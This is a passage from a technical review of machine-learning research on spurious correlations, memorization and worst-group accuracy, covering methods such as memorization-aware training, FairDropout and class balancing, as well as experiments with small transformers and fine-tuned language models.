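The spurious feature must therefore be larger in scale than the core feature, and the squared length of a noise vector must be more than four times the number of minority examples. If *d* grew only a little faster than log *n*, the noise could not fit a minority that grows in proportion to *n*, and the second half of the theorem should fail. This objection does not rule out the mechanism, but the mechanism needs much more capacity to memorize than the stated condition implies.

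The 2020 condition on informativeness compared the noise in the two features. In this calculation neither feature needs any noise, and the model relies on the spurious one because its scale is larger. This version suits photographs better, but scale in a deep network is no easier to measure than noise. It depends on how strongly the network's features respond to birds and backgrounds, and these responses change during training.

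The theorem implies that a model unable to memorize will learn the core feature under standard training. This part of the theorem fits the benchmarks poorly, because the small models in the 2020 control still had high worst-group error. A model that cannot extract the core feature accurately will still rely on the spurious feature, even if it cannot memorize.

Memorization can itself be harmful. Bayat and colleagues fitted a curve to points with noisy labels and varied the scale of the example-specific features. At a scale of 0.0001, the model learned the true curve and used those features only to absorb the label noise. At 0.001, it relied on them so heavily that it only partly learned the curve. Without them, it had to bend the curve through every noisy point, and it generalized badly.

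### Memorization-aware training

Bayat and colleagues turned their account into a training method. A network's output on an example it has memorized gives little indication of what it would have predicted otherwise, so memorization-aware training (MAT) uses predictions from networks that have not seen the example. It has four steps:

1. Train two networks on random halves of the training set, with a procedure called cross-risk minimization (XRM) that encourages each to rely on the spurious feature. Each example then gets a prediction from the network that did not train on it.
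2. Turn this prediction into probabilities, with a temperature setting that controls how confident they are.
3. Calibrate the probabilities by checking how often each true label occurs among examples with a given held-out prediction.
4. Train a new network *f* on all the data, adding the logarithm of the calibrated probabilities $\bar{p}$ to its logits: $\ell(\mathrm{softmax}(f(x) + \log \bar{p}(\cdot \mid x)),\ y)$. At test time, use *f* alone.

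In Waterbirds, for example, suppose the held-out networks rely entirely on the background. Of the 3,554 training images with a land background, 56 show waterbirds, so the added term favors "landbird" on all these images by ln(3,498/56), or about 4.1. To classify a waterbird on land correctly, *f* has to favor "waterbird" by more than that. For a landbird on land, the term already gives the correct answer. Because the term contains the background information, the new network gains little from learning it.

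The table shows the worst-group accuracy, in percent, of MAT and other methods. Logit correction, an earlier method, also shifts a network's logits by the predictions of a deliberately biased network. "XRM with group DRO" infers the groups from mistakes on held-out examples, then trains with group DRO.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
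| Standard training | validation | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 69.5 |
| MAT | validation | 88.1 | 90.5 | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| Automatic feature reweighting | validation | 90.4 | 82.0 | 73.4 | 68.7 |
| Logit correction | validation | 90.5 | 88.1 | – | 70.3 |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 86.5 | 88.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |
| Standard training | none | 66.4 | 54.3 | 67.9 | 67.2 |
| MAT | none | 88.1 | 89.9 | 73.0 | 68.1 |
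| XRM with group DRO | none | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.1 | 72.2 |

When group labels were used only for validation, MAT raised worst-group accuracy by 43 points on CelebA and 15 on Waterbirds. Average accuracy fell by about three points on CelebA and about seven on Waterbirds.

These gains are weak evidence that memorization caused the original errors. Automatic feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer, beats MAT on Waterbirds. XRM with group DRO uses the same held-out mistakes as MAT in a different way, and it nearly matches MAT on three of the four datasets and beats it on CivilComments. All three methods rely on a good estimate of which examples belong to the minority. Any method that uses this estimate to cancel the advantage of the spurious feature should help, whether or not memorization was the problem.

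It is also doubtful that MAT prevents memorization. The term it adds for each example is constant, so by the max-margin argument it stops mattering once the margins are large enough. Bayat and colleagues show in a two-dimensional example that shifting the logits can change the classifier that training converges to, but the shift in that example grows with the norm of the weights, and MAT's does not. Bayat and colleagues also stop training when worst-group validation accuracy stops improving, so part of MAT's benefit may depend on early stopping.

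### Removing channels from a trained network

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* looks for memorization inside a trained network. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet50 on Waterbirds in the standard way. They ranked its channels, the feature maps that each layer computes, by the size of their weights or by the gradient of a group's loss, then set the top one, two or three to zero. This changed accuracy on the minority groups' training images by up to 11.96 points and on the majority groups' by at most 2.15 points.

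On CelebA, zeroing a single channel shifted training accuracy by 10.2 points for the minority group and by 0.3 to 4.9 points for the others. The researchers conclude that a few "critical neurons" memorize the minority examples. However, the Waterbirds network had not fitted many of those examples to begin with:

| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
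| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |

Memorization can explain only the difference between the two columns, 12 or 13 points in each minority group. The network misclassifies 64 percent of new landbirds on water and 52 percent of the ones it trained on, so memorization does not hide most of the minority error. The network is also far from interpolating, so the experiment provides little evidence about the models that the 2020 theory describes.

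The larger shifts in the minority groups may have a simpler explanation. A group with a training accuracy near 50 percent probably has many images close to the decision boundary, so almost any disturbance will change the predictions for some of them. The largest shift is 22 of the 184 landbirds on water. The study does not report a control that zeroes randomly chosen channels, which would have shown how much of these shifts came from general fragility.

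Test accuracy offers better support for memorization, at least in one group. When the researchers zeroed the three channels with the largest weights, accuracy on waterbirds on land changed by 10.7 points on the training set but only 0.3 points on the test set, so those channels apparently held something specific to the training images. For landbirds on water, though, accuracy changed by 1.6 points on the training set and 2.2 on the test set. Even where the channels store memorized examples, zeroing them after training cannot show what the network would have learned without them.

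The researchers also intervened during training. At the start of every fine-tuning epoch, they copied the network and masked 0.01 percent of the copy's channels. They then trained the original to predict the labels and to produce features similar to the copy's. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 64.0 to 80.9 percent for the ResNet50 and from 52.7 to 76.5 percent for a small vision transformer. On CelebA, the largest gains were about 10 points.

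Besides the mask, the procedure adds image augmentations, a loss that compares features across images, and a squared-error loss on the labels. Replacing the squared error with cross-entropy cut the Waterbirds result from 80.9 to 71.3 percent, and starting the fine-tuning ten epochs earlier cut it to 65.9 percent. No reported variant removes the mask while keeping the other changes, so these results don't show that the critical neurons account for the gain.

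### Giving memorization its own neurons

In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) studied a network trained on CelebA that fit its minority training examples much better than new ones. For each of 100 blond men and 100 other people in the training set, they removed channels one at a time until the network changed its answer for that image. They chose each channel to raise the loss on that image as much as possible without raising it on a random batch of others. The images of blond men required considerably fewer removals, which was a sign of memorization in earlier work on mislabeled images.

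They then found that removing the channels tied to a single blond man raised worst-group accuracy on the test set in about 75 percent of cases. This is a more direct test than a change in training accuracy. The result is also surprising, because the same removal makes the network stop calling that man blond. This makes a general shift towards answering "blond" a less obvious explanation. But they report the test only for channels tied to blond men, so it is unclear whether removing other channels would have helped as much.

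The training method FairDropout assigns memorization to particular neurons from the start. All examples share one part of a layer, and each example also gets a fixed random selection of the remaining neurons. At test time the network uses only the shared part. In the CelebA experiment, the network used about 36 percent of the layer for each training image and only the shared 20 percent for test images.

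Worst-group accuracy was about 45 percent when the memorizing neurons were kept at test time, the same as under standard training, and about 80 percent when they were removed. Both results come from the same trained weights, so differences in training data or luck cannot explain the improvement. Turning off most of a layer might still shift all predictions towards one class, and worst-group accuracy alone cannot rule that out.

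If the FairDropout result does reflect memorization, it favors the view that memorizing neurons do harm by interfering with predictions on new images over Bayat and colleagues' view that a model which can memorize has no reason left to learn the core feature. The FairDropout network could memorize throughout training, yet its shared neurons supported a much better classifier. This agrees with the last-layer evidence that networks learn the core feature and then fail to use it.

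The gain was smaller in a broader comparison, where Nanfack and Belilovsky used no group labels and chose models by the accuracy of the worst class:

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MetaShift | MultiNLI | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1 | 57.6 | 82.1 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| FairDropout | 75.6 | 77.8 | 85.9 | 70.3 | 70.6 |
| Retrained last layer | 73.7 | 89.0 | 81.4 | 63.8 | 67.1 |
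| FairDropout and retrained last layer | 77.6 | 89.9 | 87.7 | 71.8 | 70.3 |

MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors, and MIMIC-CXR contains chest X-rays. On CelebA, choosing the model by its performance on the worst class alone brought standard training to 69.1 percent, so FairDropout's gain was 6.5 points instead of 35. On Waterbirds, FairDropout added only 0.9 points after last-layer retraining. Its benefit there probably comes from how the network uses its features, since better features should have led to a larger gain after retraining.

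In a series of CelebA runs with fewer memorizing neurons per image, worst-group accuracy fell as the shared part of the layer grew, from 71.7 percent with 20 percent of the layer shared to 59.5 percent at 40 percent and 56.1 percent at 50 percent. This may be because a larger shared part also has room to memorize. Nanfack and Belilovsky acknowledge that they assume the shared neurons memorize less and have not shown it.

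### Signs of memorization in training data

The remaining evidence is correlational. It shows that minority examples look memorized, without changing how much a network can memorize.

Bayat and colleagues scored each Waterbirds training image by how much training on it raises the probability that a model gives it the correct label. They approximated the scores with TRAK because retraining the network without each image would take too long. Under standard training, minority images had higher scores than majority images. MAT lowered the scores and made them similar across groups, and group DRO somewhat lowered the scores of waterbirds on land.

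This definition differs from the 2020 one, which used the share of an example's margin that came from its own noise. The new score's average over a group is close to the gap between the model's performance on images it has seen and on images it has not. A group with high training accuracy and low test accuracy will therefore have high scores whatever the reason for its test errors, and a method that narrows the gap will lower them. This means the scores measure the same failure and do not identify its cause.

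Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposed a way to find memorized examples with less computation. The method blurs each training image and checks whether a fully trained network's prediction changes, on the theory that predictions memorized for individual images are fragile. On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for 70.7 percent of landbirds on water and 69.6 percent of waterbirds on land, but for only 7.3 and 3.5 percent of the two majority groups. Because the majority groups are much larger, only 36.6 percent of the flagged images belonged to the minority. Retraining with the flagged images as separate groups still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3 to 80.8 percent, compared with 85.8 percent using the true groups. The experiment used one dataset and one random seed.

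The blur test finds minority images well, but the flips Kumar observed don't necessarily mean that the network had memorized those images. Blurring removes fine detail and leaves the broad colors of the background. A network that recognized a waterbird on land by a core feature, such as the shape of its bill, would also lose that detail, rely on the background instead and change its answer.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) uses the idea of memorization even more loosely, to select training data. Its method trains one network to rely on the spurious feature and a second to learn what the first has missed. It averages each example's loss over training in both networks, because earlier work had shown that this average bounds a memorization score. It then keeps examples with a high average loss in the first network and fills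 the remaining places according to the average loss in the second. Class-balanced standard training on the selected tenth of Waterbirds reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9 percent, compared with 81.2 percent for training on all the data.

A random tenth with equal groups did slightly better still, at 92.7 percent, so the benefit is probably that of balanced groups. A high loss does not have to indicate memorization either. Fazla and Hashemi prove, for a very wide network with simplified features, that minority losses rise early in training while majority losses fall if

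$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

where α is the majority fraction and $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features. At a majority fraction of 0.95, the spurious feature needs to be only about 11 percent stronger than the core feature. The loss then marks out the minority before the network has memorized anything.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested more broadly whether memorization and minority error occur together. They trained nine ResNet18 networks from random weights with standard training. Eight of the training sets each had 800 images, including eight from each minority group. The tasks included recognizing smiles in portraits, where a watermark was the spurious feature, and detecting cancer in tissue images from two hospitals whose images had different color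 casts.

Seven of the networks classified every minority training example correctly, yet their worst-group accuracy on new images was between 1.0 and 42.1 percent. The memorization account predicts this result when each minority group has eight examples, but the same result would be expected from any network with too little data to learn the exceptions.

The other two networks failed without fitting the minority. One of the smile classifiers had a worst-group accuracy of 12.5 percent in training and 7.3 percent on the test set. The ninth network classified ovarian follicles by maturity. Follicle size was a naturally occurring spurious feature, and every group had at least 93 training images. The network's worst-group accuracy was 49.4 percent in training and 48.1 percent on the test set, so it misclassified about half of that group even though memorization had almost no effect on its accuracy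 there.

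## Class balance, depth and language-model scale, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, LaBonte and colleagues compared different sizes of the kind of pretrained networks that practitioners fine-tune. They tested six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2 (a convolutional image network), three of Swin (a vision transformer) and five of BERT, ranging from 3.4 million to about 100 million parameters. Unlike Pham and colleagues, who compared sizes on unbalanced data in 2021, they balanced the classes, which requires no group labels. They also trained every network to completion without early stopping, which took about three times the usual number of steps on CelebA.

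### Three ways to balance classes

One can balance classes by discarding examples from the larger class, drawing examples from the smaller class more often (upsampling), or giving the smaller class more weight in the loss (upweighting). Upsampling and upweighting have the same objective on average and gave similar results. On CelebA and CivilComments, the two datasets with the most unequal classes, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training with both methods and ended up no better than without balancing.

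LaBonte and colleagues think the networks overfit the minority group within the smaller class. In 20 passes through CelebA, upsampling draws each image of a blond person about 67 times and every other image about 12 times, so a network has many chances to memorize the 1,387 blond men. Another possible reason, based on the max-margin analysis, is that the class weights stop mattering once a network fits all the training data. The network should then drift back to where unweighted training would have taken it, which is roughly what happened. Well-tuned early stopping seems to prevent the collapse, as we would expect under either explanation.

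Discarding data avoids the collapse, but its effect on the worst group depends on which classes contain the small groups. The table shows the expected size of each group before and after discarding data.

| Dataset | Group | All data | Classes equalized by discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1,057 |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 184 | 56 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 56 |
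| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1,057 |
| CelebA | Non-blond women | 71,629 | 12,550 |
| CelebA | Non-blond men | 66,874 | 11,717 |
| CelebA | Blond women | 22,880 | 22,880 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 | 1,387 |

Balancing the classes by discarding images from the larger one lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and raised it on CelebA. In Waterbirds, the larger class contains a small minority group, landbirds on water, which loses 70 percent of its images. The majority fraction stays at 0.95, so the background is as misleading as before and the model has fewer counterexamples to learn from. In CelebA, the larger class splits almost evenly between women and men, and the only scarce group, blond men, is in the smaller class. Discarding data keeps all of them and raises their share of the training set from 0.9 to 2.9 percent.

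LaBonte and colleagues also combined the methods, first discarding part of the larger class and then upsampling the smaller class to match. The combination had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1 percent, with a 2:1 class ratio before upsampling) and CivilComments (77.6 percent, with 3:1). On CelebA, discarding alone was better, at 74.1 percent. They chose the method and ratio by worst-group accuracy on validation data, but choosing by worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, led to the same choices.

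Accuracy gaps between groups remain after class balancing. LaBonte and colleagues measured how widely each group's features spread along their direction of greatest variance. Within each class, the minority group's features were more spread out than the majority group's in every case except one run on CelebA. On CelebA and CivilComments, the class with the larger difference in spread also had the larger accuracy gap between its groups in every run. With only two classes per dataset and three runs, this is weak evidence that the difference in spread causes the accuracy gap.

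### Size with and without balanced classes

Larger networks generally had higher worst-group accuracy when classes were suitably balanced. The gains were up to 12 points among networks that fitted their whole training set and up to 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as networks grew, and it fell most on CivilComments. Average accuracy rose with size in both cases, so it could not be used to detect these declines.

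On the image datasets, the improvement continued well past the interpolation threshold, while on CivilComments worst-group accuracy fell slightly after it. On MultiNLI, where the classes are already balanced, BERT's worst-group accuracy rose greatly with size, and no BERT model reached 100 percent training accuracy. LaBonte and colleagues link the large gain to this failure to interpolate. More simply, much of the gain may have come from the weakness of the smallest BERT, which has 4.4 million parameters and is probably poor at judging entailment in any group, leaving larger models more room to improve.

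They also reran the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues with their own training settings. On Waterbirds, class balancing made the benefit of size much larger, whether they trained the whole network or only its last layer. When they trained only the last layer, the earlier layers were not trained on Waterbirds, so the gain must come from what the larger networks learned in pretraining. On CelebA, balancing raised the worst-group accuracy of every ResNet but did not change the trend with size. ConvNeXt-V2 did improve with size on CelebA, so the benefit of size depends on the architecture as well as the balancing.

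These results narrow the 2020 claim without contradicting the experiments behind it. In the 2024 experiments, larger networks also started with better features, which was not the case in 2020. Upweighting the classes lost its effect in long training in 2024, much as reweighting the groups had in 2020.

### A task where imbalance helps

In the 2020 experiments on synthetic data, larger models had higher worst-group error only when the majority fraction was well above one-half. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) reports nearly the opposite for small transformers trained from scratch. The input is a sequence of five integers from 0 to 19, and the label is the parity of their sum (odd or even). The spurious feature, which the paper calls the shortcut, is the parity of the largest integer in one task and of the first integer in the other.

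Every training set has 16,384 sequences, but the share in which the shortcut gives the right label varies. A run counts as generalizing if, at any check during 15,000 passes through the data, the network correctly labels all 2,048 test sequences on which the shortcut is wrong. The table gives the percentage of 30 runs that generalized.

| Shortcut | Network | Shortcut right in 50% | In 70% | In 90% |
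|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest integer | 1 layer, 1 head | 33 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest integer | 1 layer, 2 heads | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Largest integer | 2 layers, 1 head | 10 | 27 | 53 |
| Largest integer | 2 layers, 2 heads | 0 | 43 | 77 |
| First integer | 1 layer, 1 head | 3 | 23 | 7 |
| First integer | 1 layer, 2 heads | 3 | 33 | 3 |
| First integer | 2 layers, 1 head | 0 | 53 | 67 |
| First integer | 2 layers, 2 heads | 0 | 67 | 77 |

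A head is one of the parallel units in a layer that determine which parts of the input to combine. A strong shortcut helped the two-layer networks and left nearly all the one-layer networks relying on it. At 90 percent, the larger networks therefore did far better on the exceptions, whereas larger networks did worse in the 2020 simulations.

At 90 percent, every network learned the shortcut first, and accuracy was soon near 100 percent where the shortcut was right and near zero where it was wrong. In most two-layer runs, accuracy on the exceptions later rose to 100 percent, sometimes after a few hundred passes and sometimes after more than 10,000. In the two-layer, two-head runs that generalized, the attention heads ended up giving the largest integer about 22 percent of their attention, compared with 62 percent in the runs that did not generalize.

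Chou and Hoang attribute this to shortcut saturation. Once a network has learned the shortcut, the examples that fit it have very little loss and hardly affect the weights. The exceptions still have large losses, so their gradients dominate. A two-layer network can use this signal to build a circuit for the true rule, while a one-layer network has no room for a second circuit. When the shortcut is right only half the time, it never saturates, so the process does not start.

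The gradient measurements support this account less than they appear to. At the end of training, the average gradient on exceptions was 8.8 times as large as on other examples in one-layer, one-head networks, and 16.8 times as large in two-layer, two-head networks. A network that knows only the shortcut does best by giving the shortcut's answer 90 percent confidence, which leaves an error of 0.1 on each ordinary example and 0.9 on each exception. Each exception then has nine times the influence of an ordinary example, but ordinary examples are nine times as common, so the two effects cancel. The ratio of 8.8 in one-layer networks is therefore what one would expect from a network that has settled on the shortcut, with no net push towards the true rule. The larger ratio in two-layer networks was measured at the end of training, when most runs had already generalized, so it may be a result of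 generalization rather than its cause. Chou and Hoang themselves describe the evidence as correlational.

The same ratio suggests that the stuck one-layer networks were not memorizing their exceptions. A network that had memorized them could keep raising its confidence in the shortcut, and the ratio on new examples would grow far beyond nine. The one-layer networks probably had enough capacity to memorize the exceptions. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained small transformers on random data and estimated that they could store about 0.78 bits per parameter. By a rough count, the one-layer networks have 33,000 parameters in their main weight matrices, enough to store about 26,000 bits at that rate, and the training labels take up only 16,384 bits. Like the networks that Delzer and Bender found failing on their own training data, these networks apparently relied on a spurious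 feature without memorizing the exceptions.

### How far the parity result extends

The effect of the ratio was more consistent across tasks than the effect of depth. Chou and Hoang also used three-valued labels, the remainder when the sum is divided by 3, so an uninformative shortcut is right a third of the time. With the first integer as the shortcut, no two-layer run generalized at a ratio of 33 percent, while 80 to 93 percent did at 15 and 50 percent. Runs seem to generalize when the shortcut carries some information, even if it is usually wrong. With the largest integer as the shortcut, however, the advantage of depth reversed. At a ratio of 50 percent, half of the one-layer, one-head runs generalized, compared with 27 percent of runs in the best two-layer setting at any ratio.

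With integers from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 19, two-layer, two-head networks generalized in all ten runs even when the shortcut was right only half the time. The smaller range allows far fewer sequences, so the training set covers about 10 percent of them instead of 0.5 percent, which may be why the rule is easier to learn. Generalization did not always last. With a stronger weight penalty, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head runs reached 100 percent on the exceptions at the 90 percent ratio, but 15 of those 21 later fell back to nearly full reliance on the shortcut.

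The parity tasks may give this result because their shortcut is part of the true rule. When the first integer is the shortcut, the exceptions are exactly the sequences whose other four integers have an odd sum. A network that has learned the shortcut therefore only has to learn when to reverse it, which means finding the parity of four integers instead of five. In photographs, knowing that there is water behind a bird does not bring a network closer to recognizing the bird's shape.

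When the shortcut is right half the time, the data contain no spurious correlation, and a network fails because it has not found the rule, perhaps because it has memorized its training set instead. It should do about as well as guessing on the exceptions, while a network that follows the shortcut gets nearly all of them wrong. In the photographs, the core feature is much easier to learn, especially after pretraining, and balanced data reliably helps.

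Chou and Hoang compared ratios at a fixed amount of data, using standard training without subsampling, reweighting or group DRO. The 2020 sweep over the majority fraction used reweighting, so the two results do not conflict directly. Still, the parity tasks show that a higher majority fraction does not always make a larger model worse on the minority. In language models, a stronger correlation more often does harm. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared training data with a spurious pattern in 10 or 90 percent of examples, using supervised fine-tuning and two methods that learn from preferences. Models often, but not always, did worse with 90 percent.

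### Larger language models with the same training data

A clean test of the effect of model size would train models of several sizes on the same data, and the Tülu 3 models come close. The research institute Ai2 built them from Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, using the same supervised fine-tuning data for all three. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental patterns in that data and tested whether the models had learned them. They added each pattern's triggering feature to a set of prompts and measured how much more often the associated behavior appeared.

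All three models had learned the three patterns tested: questions in Malay or Indonesian led to short answers, the phrase "Write a Python function" led to code without an introduction, and a mathematics problem with a character's backstory led to a particular solution format. The smallest model followed the patterns most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size.

This comparison has no minority groups like those in the image benchmarks, and it measures a change in behavior instead of an error rate. The three models also went through preference training and reinforcement learning after the shared stage. In the 8-billion-parameter model, these later stages strengthened some patterns and weakened others, so they could hide a modest effect of model size.

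Changing the data had a clearer effect. Tülu 3's fine-tuning set contains about 250 questions that credit an invention to the wrong person, such as the airplane to James Watt, each with an answer that rejects the claim. The model learned to reject true claims in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. In new training runs, Murray and colleagues reduced these errors either by removing some of the examples or by balancing them with questions that contained true claims and had correct answers.

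In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) built the correlation into the training data themselves. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 statements about pairs such as Paris and France, with each kind of fact always in its own grammatical pattern. They then tested the models on the same pairs in a pattern from another kind of fact. The table gives the percentage of correct completions for models with and without earlier instruction training.

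| Parameters | Instruction-trained, usual pattern | Instruction-trained, other pattern | Base model, usual pattern | Base model, other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93 | 42 | 91 | 35 |
| 7 billion | 92 | 51 | 92 | 47 |
| 13 billion | 94 | 40 | 94 | 37 |

The 7-billion-parameter model lost the least accuracy, and the 13-billion-parameter model lost about as much as the smallest. Larger models did do better when the test reworded a statement in a new grammatical form that was not borrowed from another kind of fact. On these statements, the instruction-trained models' accuracy rose with size from 53 to 84 percent. The correlation had no exceptions in training, so the loss of accuracy cannot come from memorizing them.

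Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, studied a task in which the model is supposed to memorize facts. They trained GPT-2-style models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on biographies of invented people. With a probability they controlled, a person's surname determined facts such as a birthplace or an employer, and otherwise the facts were random. As this probability rose, the models recalled facts about people in the training data less accurately and were less likely to answer "I don't know" about people they had never encountered. Larger models were affected about as much as smaller ones. A model has to memorize the facts that don't follow the surname pattern, so this result shows a spurious feature interfering with useful memorization.

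For models that handle both images and text, the best comparison is by Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. They tested 194 public models that match images to captions, without fine-tuning them. In 11 sets, the models differed only in the size of the image network, which gave 26 pairs to compare. The UrbanCars task is to tell city cars from country cars when both the background and a nearby object can mislead.

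| Measure | Average change with size | Larger model better | Larger model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | +2.63 points | 25 pairs | 1 pair |
| CelebA worst-group accuracy | −0.56 points | 10 pairs | 16 pairs |
| UrbanCars worst-group accuracy | −4.22 points | 12 pairs | 13 pairs |

The UrbanCars decline is concentrated in nine pairs of SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models, all trained on one Google dataset, which lose about 15 points on average. The other 17 pairs gain about 1.5 points on average. Individual results also vary widely. In one series, worst-group accuracy goes from 72.8 percent to 48.8, 70.0 and 78.4 as the network grows. Across all 194 models, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars correlated more strongly with the amount of training data (rank correlation 0.41) than with the number of parameters (0.05).

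Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, found no consistent benefit from larger models either, though they compared released models without controlling their training data. Their benchmark asks multiple-choice questions about images with a misleading element, such as an umbrella on a sunny day. Llama 3.2 got 42.6 percent right with 11 billion parameters and 38.1 percent with 90 billion, although the larger model did better on ordinary questions. Two sizes of Qwen 2.5 both scored about 42.5 percent, within half a point of each other.

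None of these studies of language and vision-language models found that larger models reliably do worse or that size removes reliance on spurious features. They mostly used ordinary training objectives without group weights, and the 2020 control had not found harm from size under standard training either.

### When a language model fits all its data

The 2020 argument concerns models that fit every training example, which language models do not come close to doing in pretraining. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measured how much random data GPT-style models could store and estimated 3.64 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model could store about 47 billion bits. Shaib and colleagues put its pretraining data at 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves about 0.016 bits per token, far less than it takes to record ordinary text exactly.

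On real text, the models in *How much do language models memorize?* memorized individual samples until their capacity was full and then began to learn general patterns. Double descent began at the same point, when the data exceeded the models' capacity. The paper's scaling law predicts that most modern language models have trained on too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether an average sample was included. A model may still memorize some unusual or often repeated texts.

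Fine-tuning sets are much smaller. A model with 1 billion parameters could store about 168,000 bits for each of the 21,606 statements that Shaib and colleagues used, if pretraining had not already used most of that capacity. Capacity is then less of a limit than the length of training. Shaib and colleagues trained for three passes, while Byrd and Lipton needed more than 100 before the effect of extreme importance weights on BERT settled.

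BERT can interpolate a classification dataset if it is trained for long enough. In the experiments of LaBonte and colleagues, it fitted all of CivilComments but not all of MultiNLI after 20 passes. The largest model came close on MultiNLI, with an average training loss of about 0.01. A misclassified example has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so this model misclassified at most about 1.4 percent of the training examples. In the 2019 experiments, BERT fitted 99.9 percent of even its worst training group on MultiNLI. BERT did not interpolate MultiNLI by the strict definition, but it had plenty of opportunity to memorize the rare groups.

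The 2020 argument is therefore most likely to apply when someone fine-tunes a language model as a classifier, making many passes over a fairly small labeled dataset and giving extra weight to rare groups. It might also apply to a model that cannot fit its whole dataset, because the linear model of Puli and colleagues needed only enough capacity to memorize the minority examples.

A small group of training examples can change a model's answers to other questions, rather than being memorized in isolation. Of the roughly 940,000 prompts in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, only 220 teach the model that Ai2 made it. Murray and colleagues found that the model sometimes also names Ai2 as the maker of other companies' models, which would not happen if it had simply memorized those 220 prompts.
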